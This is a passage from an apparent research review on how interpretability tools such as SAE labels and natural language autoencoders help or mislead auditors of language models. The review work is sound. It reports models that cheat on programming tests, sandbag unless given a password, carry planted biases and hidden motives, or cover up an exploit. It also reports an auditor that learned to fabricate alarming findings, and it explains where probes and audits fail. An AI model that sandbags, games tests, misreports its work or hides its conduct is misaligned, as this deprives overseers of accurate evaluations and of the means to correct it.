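SAE labels did help with one set of models, which express scepticism about AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. On the version trained on documents and given the lighter denial training, the chat-only agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs, and the agent with SAE labels found it in eight. The labels concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. They led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became obvious.

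However, the team chose this case as an example. If the labels made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise in about 1.5% of comparisons, so one might well turn up among 56 models. The agent's path from the labels to the right questions makes chance a less likely explanation. But the team had also used this model, along with 11 others, to choose the threshold for the filter on themes, which may have inflated the result. Some other tools also did better than the labels. Activation oracles led to success in 14 of the 16 runs, and two of the black-box tools in 15.

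Another set of models cheats on programming tests. When a problem has no solution, they write code that returns the answers the tests expect and present it as a complete solution. The SAE labels included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is very close to the right topic, but the agents then asked ordinary questions about puzzles and code and did not test for this kind of cheating.

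The agent missed the behaviour even though the label was relevant, and it is not clear that a more accurate label would have helped. The label named a subject, but the fault was in how the model handled that subject under particular conditions. To find the fault, the agent would have had to think of giving the model impossible problems with visible tests.

### Where agents followed false leads

Honesty steering hurt the agents' results the most. The team took the difference between the model's activations on an honest and a dishonest reply to the same prompt, and added it to the activations at every token while the model ran. Whenever the agent sent a message, it received both the normal reply and the steered one. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. Agents noticed the contrast with the normal replies and investigated the invented faults. Across all 56 models, about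 200 of the 896 runs succeeded, compared with about 318 for chat alone.

The main reason is more likely to be how the team tuned the tool than the distraction of getting two replies to every message. The other steering tool also gave two replies, and agents who had it did better than the chat-only agent on eight of the 14 behaviours. The team chose the steering strength largely by how often the steered replies gave evidence of the true behaviour. That measure ignores how many other faults the model confesses to, which matters a great deal to an agent that doesn't know which confession is true.

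The summaries caused a subtler problem. They came from Petri, an automated auditor that turns short scenarios into long test conversations. The team ran Petri's 106 standard scenarios on every target in advance and gave the agent summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as the chat-only agent did. In half of these runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the chat-only agent almost never raised.

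This comparison is the closest *AuditBench* comes to measuring diverted effort. One set of models agrees with users who are wrong, and the agent found this in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, up from 17 without them. Another set withholds information from users who might harm animals. The agent found this in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, down from 60 with chat alone. The gain of 24 successes on the first behaviour was therefore almost cancelled out by the loss of 23 on the second. A red team that recorded only what the summaries helped it find would have missed that loss.

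One of these diversions came from steering and the other from transcript summaries, which are black-box evidence, so neither came from a mislabelled SAE feature. *AuditBench* documents no case of an agent that followed a false lead because an SAE label was wrong. Such cases may have occurred, since Sheshadri and colleagues compared whole tools and did not compare correct labels with wrong ones. The honesty direction resembles a mislabelled feature in that its name suggests honest answers but it often produced false confessions. However, its name comes from the way the team built it, so it is not evidence about the reliability of automatic labels.

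Not every failed run involves a false lead. The team left Llama's own quirks in place, so an agent might report a real fault and still fail because it was not the planted one. In an early version of the benchmark, a mistake in the training data caused some models to finish a reply and then invent the user's next message. An agent that reported this fault would also have been marked wrong. The team found the fault in 20.3% of the transcripts it scanned, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

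### Wrong guesses that cost nothing

An agent in these experiments could make nine wrong guesses out of ten and still succeed. A red-teamer who needed three days to check each guess could spend 27 days on the wrong ones. Every target model also had a planted behaviour, so the experiments did not test whether an agent would raise a false alarm about a harmless model.

An AI auditor can learn to raise false alarms if its training gives it no reason to avoid them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models that had secret instructions to misbehave. When they rewarded it for findings that looked concerning, or just for a correct answer, it learned to make up alarming results or to state conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same target worked better, but the researchers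 also had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms rare.

Half of the best auditor's training was aimed at preventing false alarms. It scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding them and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Rosu and Wang also sorted 81,000 transcripts by strategy and found that the best auditor had stopped pressing the target to confess. It had come to rely on controlled experiments, in which it varied the scenario and compared the replies.

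The auditors had no feature labels, so an investigator can produce false leads without misleading internal evidence. If an agent that already tends to raise alarms also received an alarming label, it would probably find something to match. An experiment on labels would need to separate their effect from this tendency.

### Charging the agent for internal evidence

In *AuditBench*, reading a tool's output used none of the token budget. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) made tool use count against the auditor's limits. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to let a patient's race, gender or age influence their answers to medical questions, for example by choosing a lower dose for Asian patients. The auditor, Google's Gemma 4 31B, saw ten biased answers and then had 15 turns and 40,000 tokens to work out the bias. Each request for an internal tool used two of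 the 15 turns.

The team audited 163 of these models, three times each, and a judge scored the auditor's conclusions from 1 to 5. The tools were SAE labels, honesty steering and the Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's activations into words. All three still helped the auditor recover the race bias, but honesty steering reduced recovery of the age bias by 0.21. The SAE labels had an advantage because the team had rewritten them using clinical records, which are much like the questions in the audit.

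Deducting turns for requests makes these audits more realistic, but it also makes a worse result harder to interpret. The auditor may have done worse on age because the steered replies misled it, or because it had fewer turns left for its own questions. Giving another group of auditors irrelevant output that uses the same number of turns would help to separate these explanations. The auditor saw internal readings for the ten initial answers without using any turns, so only further requests reduced the number it had left.

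Much of the auditor's success without internal tools depended on how openly the models showed their bias. Some mentioned the patient's race or age in their written reasoning, and the more often a model did this, the better the auditor did with black-box access (correlation 0.79). Internal evidence adds less in such cases because a tester can read the reasoning.

### Neurons and written descriptions

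Shone and Dunlap audited models by comparing each neuron in a trained model with the same neuron in the original to find the ones behind the new behaviour. Their targets included models with backdoors that make them misbehave when given a hidden trigger, and models that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task. They also included models that had picked up traits through subliminal learning, in which a model learns a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to it.

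Shone and Dunlap chose relevant neurons using the passages that activate each neuron, its automatic description and the words it promotes. An auditor who works this way can check the description against both the passages and the promoted words. Comparing the model with the original also narrows the search, however the dispute over polysemantic neurons is resolved. But the comparison works best when training has added a single behaviour to a model that lacked it, and it would not help a red-teamer find faults that were already in the original.

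Free-form descriptions of activations have also helped auditors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a list of activations in words and another to rebuild the list from the description. Agents given these descriptions did better than agents without them on an automated test with a deliberately misaligned target model. Internal evidence can therefore be useful to an agent, at least when someone has planted the fault.

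### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

The same kind of description did not help with behaviours that nobody had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from models' replies, mostly to real users' prompts, and edited the prompts to find out what caused the behaviours. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain some code, and in 26 of 30 attempts the model gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. When the team renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

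The team then showed other models a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor rates an edit that works above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With SAE labels | With written descriptions |
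|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.812 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.808 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.654 |

The labels changed Opus's yes-or-no prediction for 13% of the edits that worked and 8% of those that did not, usually to "no effect". These changes introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

In one example, written descriptions of Gemma's activations misled Opus. A user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in its instructions. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and since xQc is one, Opus concluded that Gemma had thought of the name itself. Its estimate that changing the default would matter fell from 0.56 to 0.32, although changing it eliminated the behaviour. With only the transcript,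 Opus had noticed that the name appeared only in the default setting. The misleading evidence was a free-form description rather than an SAE label, but a label about celebrities could presumably mislead in the same way.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because narrow training tends to leave a concept active even when it is unrelated to the conversation. If researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min". Internal readings may show both the names and the mistake, but they rarely show a link between them.

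This is a reason to expect less from SAE labels in ordinary red-teaming than in audits of planted behaviours. The evidence is indirect, because the predictors already knew the behaviour and had to judge a possible cause, whereas a red-teamer is still looking for the behaviour. Labels might be better at suggesting ideas than at deciding between them, but Karvonen and colleagues also doubt this, at least for written descriptions. They looked at four published cases in which such descriptions had helped to explain a model's behaviour, and in each case Opus could guess the explanation from an account of the behaviour alone.

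Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that results vary with the training method even among planted behaviours. Wang and colleagues suspected that accidental damage to the models was part of the reason. They examined 19 of the models from that study and found that the logit lens revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Artificial training can therefore make a behaviour harder to find as well as easier. Results from their own medical models were also mixed. For the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models that had stayed more accurate on medical questions, but for the gender bias it revealed less in models that had kept more of their ability to chat. No single adjustment would convert a success rate on planted behaviours into one for natural behaviours.

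### An experiment that would isolate the labels

Researchers could measure how much harm wrong labels do by giving four groups of agents the same targets, budget and active features, and varying only the labels. One group would get labels that people had checked, another would get shuffled labels, and a third would get the features and their activations with no labels. The fourth would get ordinary automatic labels, to show where current practice falls between these extremes. Sheshadri and colleagues have already done much of the groundwork by releasing their models and their agent.

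Giving every feature a random label would produce what looks like nonsense, which a sensible agent would ignore, so swapping whole themes would be more realistic. For example, labels about medical advice could replace the correct labels about AI regulation throughout the run. Researchers could then directly measure the effort wasted on a false lead by recording how many tokens each agent used on medical advice before it gave up. Some targets should have no planted behaviour, and wrong guesses should count against the agent.

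With 896 runs per group, as in *AuditBench*, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about four and a half percentage points. That many runs could detect an effect as large as the one from honesty steering, but not a loss of two or three points.

The results would also give a rough idea of how many wrong labels an agent can tolerate. Let $S_c$, $S_s$ and $S_0$ be the success rates with correct, shuffled and absent labels. If success falls steadily as the share of wrong labels rises, labels stop being worth having once that share reaches

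$$w^*=\frac{S_c-S_0}{S_c-S_s}$$

Suppose agents succeed in 45% of runs with correct labels and 35% with none. If shuffled labels reduce success to 30%, labels help as long as fewer than two-thirds of them are wrong. If shuffled labels reduce it to 15%, the limit falls to one-third. Recent audits have found that 38% to 55% of labels are faulty, which is above that lower limit. But most of those faults are milder than a swapped theme, so the real limit would probably be higher. Results from the group with ordinary labels would show how much higher.

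## Human audit teams: a blinded exercise and checks before release

Human teams cannot repeat an audit as AI agents can. The evidence on them comes from a few exercises with planted faults and from developers' accounts of their audits before a model's release. After an exercise, the organisers can say which of the team's suspicions were false. In a real audit, nobody has a list of the faults to check against, so a false lead is discovered only if a later check contradicts it.

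### Five models, two of them holding back

Governments and developers test models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. These tests would be misleading if a model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, to test whether a team could catch a model doing this.

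A team of builders trained five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The other three were harmless, but the builders gave some of the models odd stylistic habits to attract suspicion. Three or four auditors then received all five models and their test scores without knowing which models were harmless. They could compare each model with a smaller one they knew was harmless, but not with the other four.

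In phase one, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. Phase two gave them another 80 hours and let them train the models as well. These were their overall estimates that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it did | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
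| Oak | Underperformed on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors' figures are better read as verdicts than as probabilities. To win, the auditors had to put every sandbagger at 90% or more and every harmless model at 50% or less, and Taylor and colleagues think this probably led the auditors to exaggerate. They classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two, while coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. In their phase-one report, they recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

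The auditors also estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging on each test, which allows a rough calculation of precision. In phase one, they gave seven combinations of model and test a probability of 75% or higher. Only one was correct, Oak on a set of hacking challenges, and they were more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where it was not. In phase two, they rated eight combinations this high, and four of them involved the harmless models Baobab and Yew.

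This precision of one in seven probably isn't typical, because the builders were trying to mislead the auditors. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the auditors had only 40 person-hours but caught one of two sandbaggers and suspected none of the harmless models. Taylor and colleagues think there were no false alarms because the models had no distracting habits. They also note that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates.

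### How harmless models came to look guilty

Most of the phase-one predictions came from prompting. The auditors reasoned that an unusual instruction might make a sandbagger do better, while a harmless model would improve little. They tried worked examples and sixteen other instructions, some of which, such as Bible verses, should not have helped any model. Harmless models often improved as much as the sandbaggers or more, and Cedar improved less than Yew. The known harmless model was a poor guide to what was normal, because different harmless models responded to different prompts.

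The search was also large enough to produce false discoveries. Testing sixteen instructions on five tests makes 80 comparisons for each model. If each comparison has a one in twenty chance of a false positive, about four will look suspicious even in a model with no hidden behaviour. Repeating each test many times would have reduced the noise, but the auditors found it hard to run enough repeats.

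Transcripts also misled the auditors, who had AI agents compare each model's transcripts with those of the known harmless model. One agent reported strong evidence that Baobab was sandbagging on hard science questions, although Baobab had scored 49.9% and the comparison model 30%. The agent argued that a score so close to 50% might have been deliberately chosen to look neither weak nor strong, but this reasoning could make almost any score look suspicious.

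Yew was essentially a copy of the comparison model, but the builders had disguised it as a larger one. The auditors expected more from a model of that apparent size, so its ordinary mistakes, such as repeating failed commands, made them suspicious. An alarming feature label could similarly make a tester suspicious of behaviour they would otherwise consider normal.

### Internal probes and a true lead that the team dropped

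The auditors' internal evidence came from linear probes, simple classifiers that score a model's activations. To make a deception probe, they told a model to play an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with true or false statements, and trained the probe to distinguish the honest cases from the dishonest ones. The name "deception probe" comes from these training examples, so, like a feature label, it may not describe what raises the score on other inputs.

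These probes gave the best evidence of phase one. Cedar scored high across many tests, in both a middle layer and the last one, and no other model did so as consistently. Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that the scores were lower when Cedar had its password and was not sandbagging. The auditors saw the high scores at the time but did not trust them enough to act on them, and they recommended Cedar for deployment.

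The auditors had reason to distrust the probes. The stylistic habits set them off in both Baobab and Oak, as the builders had expected. The auditors could see which passages were responsible but had no clean way to correct for them.

Maple, by contrast, looked suspicious because its test scores were above the auditors' baseline, which came from a small set of ordinary assistant conversations. When Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set, the difference disappeared. The same could happen with an SAE feature, because whether its activation counts as unusually high also depends on the baseline text.

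One precaution that worked was to prompt each model to underperform and check whether its deception score rose as its test results fell. Oak's score did not rise, so the auditors ignored its probes. They were right to, because Oak's scores turned out to be no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. But the check did not give them enough confidence in Cedar's probes. Taylor and colleagues think a closer look at the words that raised Cedar's scores could have helped, although it would not have been conclusive.

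### Suspicions that carried over into phase two

In phase two, the auditors trained each model on a single correct answer from a test and measured how much the model improved. Cedar improved so much, on so many tests, that the auditors reversed their verdict on it. They cleared Maple. Baobab stayed under suspicion because it gained ten percentage points on the science questions, but even the model known to be harmless gained ten points on one set of questions.

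They ran out of time before they could train Yew, so their 95% from phase one did not change. Later analysis indicates that training would probably have lowered it. They trained Oak only on other kinds of tests, saw no improvement on the hacking challenges, and dropped a correct suspicion. Training on a single example from the hacking challenges would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

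Two of the game's organisers, Taylor and Bloom, wrote in a commentary that this kind of training might have been enough if the auditors had had more time and other methods hadn't already misled them. This comes close to a documented case of false leads causing a human team to miss a finding. The time lost to false leads can't be calculated, because the published time limits cover whole phases and aren't broken down by method or suspicion.

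### SAE labels with the answers known

The auditors did not use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, when they knew that Cedar and Oak were sandbaggers, Taylor and colleagues applied public SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, the model the builders had made them from, to both.

Some of the most active features had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which a team could take as weak evidence that a model was knowingly making mistakes. Another feature, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", was more active on tests than in ordinary chats when Cedar was sandbagging. But it was not among the most active features, so a team without the answers might have missed it. Its activation also correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging.

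The original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, produced an equally suspicious result. Its most active feature on the tests was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model had not explicitly refused anything. The feature was not among the top 20 in ordinary chats. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who saw this could have taken it as evidence of sandbagging. The automatic label could have started a false lead, but nobody in the game followed it, so the time it would have wasted is unknown.

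The organisers disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped. Taylor and Bloom describe their own exploration as fairly quick and say it may have left too much room for personal interpretation. The summary on the AI Security Institute's website, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, is more favourable and describes SAEs as useful for identifying sandbagging, though fragile.

A deception feature may also have had little to detect. The builders trained both sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, and Taylor and Bloom suspect that neither represents itself as deliberately underperforming. If so, inactive deception features would have been weak evidence that the models were not sandbagging.

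### Describing one activation at a time

In audits of models before release, Anthropic has used the free-form descriptions of activations discussed earlier. They come from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns the list of activations $\mathbf h$ at a single token into a description $z$, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the list from $z$ alone. Training reduces the average error

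$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\|\mathbf h-R(z)\|^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt list. The team measures success by the share of variance that the descriptions account for:

$$1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\|\mathbf h-\bar{\mathbf h}\|^2}$$

This is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average list $\bar{\mathbf h}$, and 1 if it rebuilds every list perfectly. The NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

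An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so both copies first learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each passage, Opus guesses what a model reading it would be thinking about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

An NLA's description does not depend on top-activating examples, so it avoids the problem of a label that fits only a feature's strongest activations. But it is harder to check, because it applies to one token in one text, while a tester can compare a feature's label with other passages that activate the feature. Reading activations this way is also slow. The NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical, and someone has to choose which tokens to examine.

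### Leads in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model also still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts with five different languages, the descriptions referred to the right language well before the model switched to it.

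The team guessed from this that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language. They could check this guess without relying on the NLA, and they later found such examples in the training data.

Another case could easily have become a false lead. The auditors had rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, even though it had been instructed to report results accurately. The descriptions mentioned deception, which might have led a red-teamer to spend days testing whether the model misleads users about its tools.

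The team concluded instead that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not been planning to deceive, because the references to deception appeared only at the token where Opus gave the answer. They then traced which SAE features had contributed to the answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active from the start, and the model had relied more on this early result than on the tool's output. The tracing supports the explanation that Opus had already worked out the answer, but it doesn't directly rule out an intention to hide the conflict. The case against that intention still depends on where the references to deception appeared.

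The audit also looked for signs that Opus suspected it was being tested but did not say so. The team took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated such a suspicion. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 26% of problems on a standard coding benchmark and less than 1% of ordinary chats from users who had agreed to the use of their data.

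A rule that flags a transcript when only one of 50 descriptions indicates suspicion is sensitive to errors. If each description wrongly indicated suspicion one time in a thousand, independently of the others, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. It flagged two of 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic. The team read both and found conversations about designing evaluations, so the flags were false leads even though the descriptions were accurate about the topic.

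Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the team changed things that should affect its suspicion. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests. When they steered the model with a direction for being tested, the share rose or fell as expected. These results support using the measure to compare tests, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The measure can also miss cases. In one test, Opus openly mentioned its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant part of a long reply.

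### A benchmark with a hidden motive

For the misaligned-model test mentioned earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed biases in the scoring model used during training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviours. Anthropic reports that it succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with NLAs and no access to the training data. Without NLAs it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools, and SAEs did not reliably help.

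That is a large relative improvement, though at least 85% of the runs with NLAs still failed. NLAs mainly helped the agent connect a behaviour it had seen to the hidden motive, but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours it found. When the agent could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, it often found them almost immediately, and the team describes the NLAs as almost a distraction in that setting.

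The choice of layer also mattered. The team read activations just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for these biases. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the motive. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose. As in *AuditBench*, the exercise included no harmless targets, so it could not test for false alarms.

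### How a false description can pass

The descriptions often contain plainly false claims. One NLA description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the text. It is unknown whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the claims most likely to interest a red-teamer.

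Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The preceding text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. The descriptions were still informative, since a judge who saw only the description could pick the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. For example, when a text was about to give a musician's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description correctly indicated that a real name was coming but gave several wrong ones. Lek and colleagues checked claims only against the preceding text, so a claim could count as unsupported and still be right about what the model was representing.

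When they trained new NLAs, unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. In Anthropic's own runs, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat, so better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either case.

This happens because training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can do this while wrongly explaining what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by changing one claim in each description to a fluent falsehood. A stand-in for the reconstructor then picked the matching activation from 40 candidates 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% of the time with the falsified ones.

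The false claim adds little error because the rebuilt list already differs from the real one, and the claim moves it almost at right angles to that difference. If the rebuilt list is 10 units from the real one and the false claim moves it 1 unit sideways, for example, the new distance is $\sqrt{10^2+1^2}$, or about 10.05. The measured increase was 0.06 degrees, compared with nearly 24 degrees for a description of a different activation.

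In the earlier invented shop example, an NLA might describe the model as planning to hide the product's defect when it was planning to mention it. If the penalty for that error is as small as for those in the experiment, training would hardly discourage it. But a tester who believed the description would start on a three-day false lead.

The initial summaries also affect the descriptions. Lek and colleagues cite a study that found that NLAs with different starting points could reach similar reconstruction accuracy even though their descriptions differed in plausibility. Under the usual method, the descriptions also became less plausible during training. So two teams could have equally good reconstruction scores and get quite different leads from the same activation.

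### Changing the reward

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding true claims directly. After 500 rounds of normal training, they added 50 in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and several possible continuations, and gave it a score $s$ from 1 to 9. The new reward was

$$r'=r+\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

where $r$ is the usual reward for good reconstruction. The addition ranges from $-\beta$ for the worst score to $+\beta$ for the best, and the researchers chose $\beta$ so that it accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. The accuracy of checkable claims improved substantially. The NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations, but its other results did not get meaningfully worse.

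An earlier attempt penalised false claims throughout training, and the descriptions became vague. For a notice about Korean-language courses that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA named Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA with constant supervision mentioned only a "likely university setting". Such a description would mislead fewer testers but also give them less to follow up.

The judge is instructed neither to reward nor to penalise claims that cannot be checked, including those about the model's inner state. An NLA could therefore become reliable about names and dates without becoming more reliable about whether a model intends to deceive, which matters for red-teaming. The changes also did not help with a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have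 done otherwise. That would fit the study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which internal evidence did not improve predictions.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows it to left or right is informative, but the average of those two directions is zero, the same as the average of all four. A reconstructor that has to make one guess therefore gains nothing from the description, and the verbaliser gets no extra reward for it. In the new method, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy could be pointing either up or right, the description shows that the direction is right, so the verbaliser is rewarded. Across three models, this kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge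 that the method still does not reward truth directly.

### Why published cases favour successes

The false deception reading and the two coding sessions are useful because they show auditors setting internal evidence aside, whereas most published cases end with a discovery. Bazzani and Mossing, for example, introduce NLAs with two such cases from later audits. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply had mentioned. In the other, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released only to selected partners, removed evidence of an exploit, and the NLAs described this as an attempt to avoid detection.

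System cards, the long safety reports that developers publish with new models, are organised in a way that encourages leaving out false leads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has case studies on misrepresented tool results and unexpected language switching, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview groups internal analyses under headings such as overly aggressive actions and covering up wrongdoing. A lead that came to nothing has no obvious place in these categories, and a team with a deadline has little reason to write one up.

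Case studies like these can show that internal evidence sometimes leads to a real fault, but not how often. Five published successes could come from six leads or from sixty, a precision of 83% or 8%. The sandbagging game avoided this problem because the auditors had to commit to a judgement on every model before they saw the answers, so the published result included their mistakes.

The missing figures would be especially useful for SAE labels. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview audit, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Counting how many such features the auditors investigated, and how many proved irrelevant, would give the first estimate of the labels' precision in a real audit.

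## What a false lead costs and how to keep the cost low

No red team has published the precision of its label-based leads or the hours it spent on them, so any estimate of the time lost to false leads has to start from assumptions. A simple calculation shows which assumptions matter most and when a quick check saves more time than it takes.

### When leads beat untargeted testing

Suppose a tester reads the labels of many features and flags the ones that sound dangerous. The precision of the resulting leads depends on three rates. The base rate $b$ is the share of features that reflect a real problem in the model's behaviour. The hit rate $h$ is the share of those features that the tester flags, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of all other features that the tester also flags. Precision is then

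$$P=\frac{bh}{bh+(1-b)f}$$

Because accurate labels can also produce false leads, better labelling would reduce $f$ without bringing it to zero.

If a lead takes $c$ hours on average to confirm or dismiss, following leads produces $P/c$ finds per hour. The alternative is untargeted testing, in which the tester tries a wide range of prompts without using internal evidence. If that produces $u$ finds per hour, leads are the better use of time when

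$$\frac{P}{c}>u$$

The opportunity cost of a false lead, calculated from the same numbers, is $cu$ finds. If a lead takes eight hours and untargeted testing finds a problem every 60 hours, each false lead loses the team about 0.13 of a find. The formula weights all finds equally, but a team could count a severe fault as several finds.

### An invented example with 1,000 features

Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features, of which 10 reflect real problems. A tester flags 8 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 107 leads are real, a precision of 7.5%, even though the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. At eight hours per lead, following all of them takes 856 hours, or 107 hours per real problem found. Untargeted testing that took 60 hours per problem would be faster.

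Now suppose the tester first spends half an hour checking each lead, and the check passes 90% of the real leads and 20% of the false ones. The checks take 53.5 hours. About 27 leads remain, of which 7.2 are real on average, and following them takes another 216 hours. The total is about 270 hours, or 37 hours per find, which makes following leads faster than untargeted testing.

In general, if a check takes $t$ hours and passes a share $q$ of real leads and $r$ of false ones, the number of finds per hour is

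$$\frac{Pq}{t+c\,[Pq+(1-P)r]}$$

The check loses 0.8 of a find but saves about 587 hours, enough to make nearly ten finds in untargeted testing. The check is therefore worthwhile unless untargeted testing would be unlikely to uncover the lost find, such as a fault with a rare trigger. If the check passed more than about 40% of the false leads, the tester would do better to ignore the labels and test without them.

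The result depends just as much on the hours per lead. The shop test described earlier took three days. At 24 hours per lead, each find would take 321 hours without the check and 97 with it, so even following checked leads would be slower than untargeted testing.

### How the base rate changes the answer

The tester does not know how many features reflect real problems, and the answer is very sensitive to this number. The table keeps everything else in the example the same:

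| Real features per 1,000 | Precision before the check | Hours per find without the check | Hours per find with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 507 | 154 |
| 5 | 3.9% | 207 | 67 |
| 10 | 7.5% | 107 | 37 |
| 20 | 14.0% | 57 | 23 |
| 50 | 29.6% | 27 | 14 |

With fewer than about 6 real features per 1,000, untargeted testing is more efficient than following leads, even if the tester checks every lead. With more than about 19, following leads is more efficient even without the check, though checking still saves effort. Between those numbers, following leads is more efficient only if the tester checks them. A model that has already been through several rounds of testing probably has fewer faults left, but that slows untargeted testing too, so testers have to estimate the efficiency of both methods again.

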